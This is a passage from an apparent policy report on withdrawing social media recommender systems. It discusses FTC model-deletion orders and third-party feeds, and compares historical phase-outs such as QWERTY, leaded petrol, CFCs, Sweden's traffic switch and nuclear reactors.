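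In the United States the main objection to such laws is constitutional. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block California's law, arguing that choosing what to show people is speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the law while the case continued. Even if such laws fail in court, companies could still offer a switch voluntarily.

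Some critics think Australia's law does too little. UTS (2026), a University of Technology Sydney analysis of the draft, predicts that in practice the duty of care will not cover risks to elections or media freedom, which the EU's law does cover. If so, an Australian regulator would have no basis for demanding a change like Facebook's emergency measures of 2020.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than any opt-out law by ordering companies to destroy models they built with data they had no right to use. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had obtained on millions of Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed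 to destroy algorithms built with children's data from its weight-loss app and to pay $1.5 million.

Orders to delete a model are meant to stop a company from keeping the benefit of unlawful data. Deleting only the data would not achieve this, because the model has already learned from them. Suppose 1 per cent of the records used to train a recommender came from children whose parents had not consented. If the order covers every model derived "in whole or in part" from these records, the company has to delete the entire model, even though the other 99 per cent of the records were lawful.

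It could then train a new model on the lawful records. But many of those records are adults' responses to videos that the old model chose partly from what it had learned from the children's data. Whether these responses also count as derived from the unlawful data would depend on the wording of the order. It is even harder to apply the order to a recommender that trains continuously, because every version starts from the previous version's parameters, so one batch of unlawful data in March could affect all the versions in use by December.

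A deletion order also limits rollback, because the company would have to destroy the saved copies of its old models along with the current one. It could go back only to a version from before the unlawful collection began, if it still had one. The orders so far have concerned a consultancy, a photo app and similar businesses, none of which ran a large social feed. If the FTC issued such an order over Instagram, Meta would have to replace many connected models by a deadline or run the feed without them, and it would probably fight the order for years.

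### Letting someone else supply the recommender

Another proposal is to separate the platform from the recommender, so that users can choose who orders their feed. When the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act in 2021, Panoptykon campaigned for an amendment that would have made the largest platforms accept third-party recommenders. The final Act requires them only to offer an option without profiling. Szymielewicz still favours opening this market, because rules on risk depend on platforms reforming themselves.

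Bluesky already lets users choose feeds run by outside developers, who can select posts by any rule they like. When a user opens one of these feeds, the app requests a list of post identifiers from the developer's server, then fetches the posts from the network. If she gets tired of the feed, she can switch to another in a few seconds, at no charge, and keep her account, her friends and the accounts she follows.

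Outside recommenders are easy to support on Bluesky because posts there are public. Facebook posts are often visible only to friends, so an outside recommender would need to read what a user's friends had shared with her, although they had never agreed to deal with that company. Cambridge Analytica obtained much of its data through an outside app with similar access. Facebook could instead run the outside company's ranking program on its own servers and send no posts out. That would protect privacy better, but Facebook would then control which posts the program received to rank and how fast it ran.

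Cost is another difficulty. If an independent recommender had a million users who each opened the app ten times a day, and it scored 1,000 candidates each time, it would have to make 10 billion predictions a day, or about 116,000 a second. In most versions of the idea, the platform keeps the advertising income, so the supplier would have to charge users, show its own ads or depend on donations. A supplier that relied on advertising might soon optimise for engagement as well.

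New suppliers would also lack the platform's log of users' past behaviour. They could start with what users tell them, as the Commission wants TikTok to do, or ask the platform to hand over each user's history. The history would make the first week's feed much better but carry over some of the old recommender's influence.

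## Historical comparison: older technologies that were hard to withdraw

Drivers could buy leaded petrol for almost a century, although within a few years of its invention the lead additive was killing the workers who made it. Sweden, by contrast, moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in one morning. Five factors help to explain why some technologies are much harder to withdraw than others: whether there was a substitute, how many people and organisations had to change together, who paid, whether the change could happen in stages, and what remained afterwards.

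### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its type bars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so he rearranged the letters until they jammed less often. The gun maker Remington took over production in 1873 and almost completed the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 of these machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters without type bars, some with a middle row of ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

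David's explanation is touch typing, which began on Remington machines in the late 1880s. Touch typists had to memorize a keyboard's layout, so each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY more worth learning, and each typist who learned it made the machine more useful to other offices. Typists found it hard to switch layouts, while manufacturers could change theirs cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

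The main alternative to QWERTY was a layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. David cited experiments in which the US Navy recovered the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) examined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any other design. *Typing Errors* (1996), their shorter account in *Reason* magazine, describes how they finally found a copy of the Navy report in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

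The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard for 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75 per cent. Another 18 typists practised on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. The report didn't explain how the Navy chose either group. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was then the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and another researcher later reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

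In the 1950s the US government commissioned a more careful test. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed on the new keyboard. With further training they then improved more slowly than ten similar typists who practised on QWERTY. In a 1973 study at the manufacturer Western Electric, six typists were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak's keyboard after 104 hours of training. At that rate an employer would need

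104 / 0.026 = 4,000 hours

of typing to recover the training time, or about two years of full-time work. Practice on QWERTY might have produced the same gain for less.

These samples are also tiny, so they cast more doubt on the Navy's spectacular result than on the existence of any advantage. They also don't establish how QWERTY became the standard. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) supports David's view that particular historical circumstances strongly influenced QWERTY's development, which can be true even if the keyboard is perfectly good.

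Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. The result is evidence against lock-in being common, but laboratory participants don't have years of practice to lose by switching.

Computers later made it almost free to change a keyboard's layout. The Apple IIc, a home computer of the 1980s, had a built-in switch between QWERTY and Dvorak, but few computer users have adopted Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that it offers too little benefit, while David would point to the effort of relearning. Low use fits both explanations, much as a low opt-out rate from a personalised feed can mean that users are satisfied or that they haven't bothered to change it. Unlike learning a new keyboard layout, reading posts in time order doesn't take 100 hours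 of training, so retraining explains little of the low opt-out rate.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, chemists at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio found that a lead compound stopped "knock", the uneven burning of cheap petrol that can wreck an engine. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, workers at the factories that made the compound soon began to die, including five in New Jersey. Sales continued, and by the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead. In 1979 a study by the paediatrician Herbert Needleman linked lead in schoolchildren's teeth to lower IQ and behavioural problems. Many rich countries gave up leaded petrol over the next two decades, but 117 countries still used it in 2002.

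Refiners who took lead out of petrol had to raise its octane rating, which measures resistance to knock, with new equipment or other additives. They could not just return to the lead-free petrol sold before the 1920s, because carmakers had since designed engines that needed higher octane. A company that restores an old ranking model can meet the same problem when the rest of its system has changed.

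The need for compatibility with other car parts also helped to end leaded petrol. Carmakers began to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, and one tank of leaded fuel can destroy a converter. Each new car with a converter therefore increased demand for unleaded petrol. In the United States, filling stations sold both fuels for years, so owners of older cars could keep using leaded petrol until they scrapped them.

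The later phase-out of leaded petrol depended on persuading governments and oil companies. From 2002, a partnership led by UNEP helped African refineries to convert, encouraged importing countries to buy unleaded fuel, and published a study to counter the belief that unleaded fuel damaged engines. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded petrol by 2006. The remaining countries took another 15 years, partly because Innospec, the last manufacturer of the lead compound, resisted. In 2010 the company pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped producing it in 2020 and needed ten months to clean its storage tanks and distribution networks before sales ended in July 2021.

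UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that the bans prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion each year. UNEP ran the campaign, and any such total depends on many assumptions, but the benefit would still far exceed the cost of converting refineries even if the estimate were ten times too high. Refiners and motorists paid for the conversion, but the delay before it had harmed children, who had no say in it. Lead from exhausts remains in soil and dust, and it can stay in a person's bones for decades. Many small piston aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

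### Chlorofluorocarbons

Thomas Midgley, the inventor of leaded petrol, also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the late 1920s. They made refrigerators safer because they do not burn and are far less poisonous than the gases they replaced. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and insulating foam. But CFCs are stable enough to reach the upper atmosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from that light.

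The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Substitutes were not yet ready for every purpose.

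The treaty could work without certainty because governments could tighten it as they learned more. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their own date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money from a fund that rich countries paid into. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a manufacturer could not easily escape the rules by moving abroad.

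A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. DuPont had opposed regulation, but it later supported international limits and expected to sell the substitutes. A common deadline prevented its competitors from continuing to sell CFCs, which were cheaper.

Much of what the industry released is still in the air. A molecule of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about 100 years on average. After *t* years, the share left from any one release is roughly

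share left = e^(−t/100)

which gives 74 per cent after 30 years and 37 per cent after a century. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s. Old refrigerators and foam in buildings also still contain CFCs that can leak out. Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

Outsiders can check compliance with the CFC ban by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising although production had officially stopped, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The scientists didn't need any factory's records, whereas researchers who want to know whether TikTok has retrained its American recommender depend on what the company discloses.

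### Sweden changes sides

Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left while their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which gave drivers a poor view when they overtook. Even so, 83 per cent of voters rejected switching to the right in a 1955 referendum. Parliament approved the switch anyway in 1963, when the number of cars was growing fast and a later change would have cost more.

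Driving on the right cannot begin with a small trial. If a share *p* of drivers keeps right and the others keep left, and any two may meet, the share of meetings that put both cars on the same side of the road is

2p(1 − p)

With 10 per cent of drivers on the right, that is 18 per cent of all meetings. Everyone had to move at once.

The government therefore prepared for four years. Workers moved signs and rebuilt junctions, and bus companies needed vehicles with doors on the other side. Early on Sunday 3 September 1967, the government kept most private traffic off the roads. At 4:50 a.m., the remaining vehicles stopped, crossed carefully to the other side and waited until 5:00. By the usual estimate, the change cost about 630 million kronor, or 80 kronor for each of Sweden's 7.9 million inhabitants. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove more carefully, and returned to their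 earlier level within about two years.

The new rule of driving on the right needed little enforcement after the first morning, since anyone who kept to the left would meet oncoming cars. The need to match other drivers, which normally makes a convention hard to change, supported the new one once everyone had switched. The government needed the power to set a date and enough public trust for people to follow it, though most voters had not wanted the change.

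### Light-water reactors

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to cool its fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use gas and graphite, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) starts from the view that light water dominates the market despite being inferior to other designs. It attributes this dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early for its submarines and developed it intensively. When electricity companies began to order reactors, American manufacturers already had experience with that type.

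Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* adds that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Governments played a leading part in the choice of light water instead, largely for reasons other than the designs' merits. Later orders gave light-water suppliers more practice, and regulators learned to judge new plants by comparing them with familiar ones.

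Cowan's case is stronger evidence that an early lead can last than that light-water reactors were worse than their rivals. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) describes the rejected alternatives as "both safer and more economical". But Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors and suffered long delays and high costs, and France abandoned its own gas-cooled design for light water around 1970. The alternatives might have improved with as much investment as light water received, but nobody can now test this.

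Converting a light-water nuclear plant to another design is too expensive, so a country that wants a different type of reactor has to wait for its old plants to wear out or close them early. Germany chose to give up nuclear power instead. It agreed on an exit around 2000, extended the deadlines in 2010, and reversed the extension after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The last three German reactors closed in April 2023. The government agreed to pay the electricity companies about €2.4 billion in compensation, and the country still has to dismantle the plants and find a permanent place for the waste.

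### Five answers

| Case | Substitute | Who had to move | Who paid | In stages? | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Dvorak's layout, with a disputed benefit | Typists, employers, schools and manufacturers | Typists and employers would have paid for retraining | Yes, one typist at a time | QWERTY itself, and typists' habits |
| Leaded petrol | Unleaded petrol with octane from other sources | Refiners, carmakers and filling stations, country by country | Refiners and motorists | Yes | Lead in soil, dust and bones |
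| CFCs | Other chemicals, some not ready in 1987 | A few producers, many users and almost every government | Industry, its customers and a fund from rich countries | Yes, by use, date and country | Gases in the atmosphere, old refrigerators and foam |
| Driving on the left in Sweden | Driving on the right | Every road user in the country | The public | No | Very little |
| Light-water reactors | Other reactors or other sources of power | Electricity companies, suppliers and regulators | Electricity customers, companies and taxpayers | Yes, one plant at a time | Waste and radioactive buildings |

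Older technologies were easier to withdraw when somebody could set a date for everyone and those who had to change would not lose business to those who did not. Nobody had the authority to set such a date for typewriters in the 1890s. These conditions mattered more than the number of people who had to change, which does not predict the difficulty very well. Nearly eight million Swedes switched to right-hand traffic in one morning, while the last few refineries took years to stop adding lead to petrol.

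Staged withdrawal made it easier to pay for the change and gave engineers time to improve the substitutes. But it also gave companies time to resist and let more harm build up. Quick withdrawal is therefore best when a good substitute is ready, as it was in Sweden.

### How institutions grow around a technology

In *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000), Gregory Unruh argued that industrial economies depend on fossil fuels because technologies and institutions have grown up together. He called the combination a techno-institutional complex. For example, governments tax fuel and spend the money on roads, more roads encourage driving, and more driving brings in more tax. Universities train engineers to design engines, banks lend money for cars, and drivers form associations that campaign for better roads. A cleaner car must therefore compete with these arrangements as well as with the petrol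 engine.

Unruh's argument explains why the owner's consent may not be enough to withdraw a technology. If Ford decided to stop making petrol cars, the roads, fuel taxes and suburbs would remain, and other companies would sell petrol cars to the people in those suburbs. His account is less useful for predicting when such a system will break down, because almost any surviving institution can count as a reason why change is slow. It is easier to withdraw one ingredient than a whole system. Carmakers, refiners and governments also backed leaded petrol, but it disappeared while petrol cars survived.

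Institutions have also begun to form around recommenders. Advertising agencies plan campaigns around automated feeds, publishers employ specialists who study ranking changes, and some creators earn their living from recommended videos. Companies that sell advice on how to rank well would have to find other work if every feed became chronological. But these institutions are young, and most have already had to adapt to several versions of each feed.

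Researchers on deliberate discontinuation study how people dismantle established technologies. *Killing the coal* separates technologies that fade out by themselves from those that governments, companies or campaigners phase out. In *Conceptual aspects of discontinuation governance*, Stegmaier writes that discontinuation is the opposite of continuation, not of innovation. A country can build many wind farms and still keep all its coal plants, just as a platform can add a chronological feed without retiring its recommender.

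*The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014) examines how the European Union withdrew the traditional light bulb. Campaigners, companies and officials first had to agree that the bulb wasted energy, since few people had thought of it as a problem. The European Commission then used an existing law on product design, so it did not need a new procedure. It consulted the lighting industry, environmental groups and national governments. When critics raised health concerns about the replacement bulbs, it asked scientists for a report, which found most of the concerns unfounded.

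The EU's ban on incandescent bulbs began with 100-watt bulbs in 2009 and extended to weaker ones in stages until September 2012. This gradual schedule gave manufacturers time to improve the replacements, as LED lamps were not ready for the market until 2011. Many citizens objected only after the decision, with petitions and the documentary *Bulb Fiction*. By then the main manufacturers supported the Commission. Stegmaier and colleagues call the case exceptional because it met relatively little resistance and had broad support.

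Stegmaier and colleagues use the word "aftercare" for the work that remains after an official end. After the phase-out of incandescent bulbs, governments still had to deal with old stock in shops and with special bulbs for medical and design uses. They also had to plan the exit from compact fluorescent lamps, a replacement that contains mercury. Similarly, the pesticide DDT remains legal for controlling disease-carrying insects, although countries have banned it in farming. Stegmaier and colleagues point out that the effort to end a system may last longer than the system did.

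A company that withdrew a recommender would also need to look after the recommender's old training log and spam controls, and the creators who depended on it. A law that only required a switch-off date would leave all this to the company.

### How far the comparison applies to recommenders

A recommender is physically much easier to withdraw than lead in petrol. Meta owns the ranking models for Facebook and Instagram and runs them on its own machines, whereas ending leaded petrol meant persuading refineries in a hundred countries and waiting for people to scrap old cars. Stegmaier and colleagues mention the trouble Microsoft had in ending Windows XP, an old operating system that people kept on their own computers. Instagram users cannot keep using a ranking model after Meta deletes it.

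Engineers also change recommenders all the time, and they can start with a few users, because users don't all need to be on the same version. For these reasons, a recommender ought to be easier to reverse than any of the five technologies, at least technically.

The substitute for a recommender system is much less clear than it was for these older technologies. When Sweden switched sides of the road, there was only one alternative, and everyone could see that it worked. A platform's users would disagree about which fallback is best. Cars still ran on unleaded petrol, but a chronological feed may not do what people wanted from TikTok at all.

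The effects of recommenders are also harder to measure. Doctors can test a child's blood for lead and scientists can sample the air for CFCs, even if a company objects, but no comparable test shows how much a recommender has changed a user's opinions. Leaded petrol harmed people for decades even though the harm was measurable, so the disputed harms of recommenders are unlikely to lead to a worldwide ban soon.

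The manufacturers' interests are another difference. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and lighting companies could sell more efficient bulbs. A platform that replaces its recommender with a better one may also gain from the change, as X hoped to, but one that switches to a plain chronological feed has nothing new to sell. Requiring all platforms to switch on the same date would at least remove much of their fear of losing customers to rivals, as the treaty did for CFC producers.

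Most of these cases are replacements. Refrigerators kept working with other gases, and better lamps replaced incandescent bulbs. Sweden replaced driving on the left with driving on the right everywhere at once, and switching back a year later would have required another national effort. The withdrawal of leaded petrol is the closest to a rollback, since refiners went back to fuel without lead, although they had to adapt it to newer engines. Germany's exit from nuclear power most resembles a switch-off, with other sources of electricity as the fallback. Dvorak's keyboard is more like an optional setting that each user can choose but most ignore.

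### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

People remember technologies that were very hard to remove, or whose removal was a triumph. Historians rarely write about office software that a company dropped without complaint. Suppose that 1,000 technologies have disappeared, 950 easily and 50 with great difficulty. If historians write about 2 per cent of the easy cases and 80 per cent of the hard ones, they will cover 19 easy cases and 40 hard ones. A reader would think that about two-thirds of withdrawals are difficult, when the true share is 5 per cent.

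Other technologies disappear before the public has heard of them. *Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation* lists innovations that never launch, and promising ones that fail during their introduction, as forms of decline. Stegmaier and colleagues also write that abandonment happens more often than one would expect. Their examples include Siemens, which stopped building nuclear power plants in 2011, and the American Moon landings.

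Famous successes can make withdrawal look easier than it is. The Montreal Protocol became a model for environmental treaties because it worked so well, but it dealt with a small group of producers that had substitutes to sell. A government that copied it for recommenders would have no such group. These five cases can show which conditions made a withdrawal easier or harder, but the share that succeeded can't be used to estimate the odds for a recommender.
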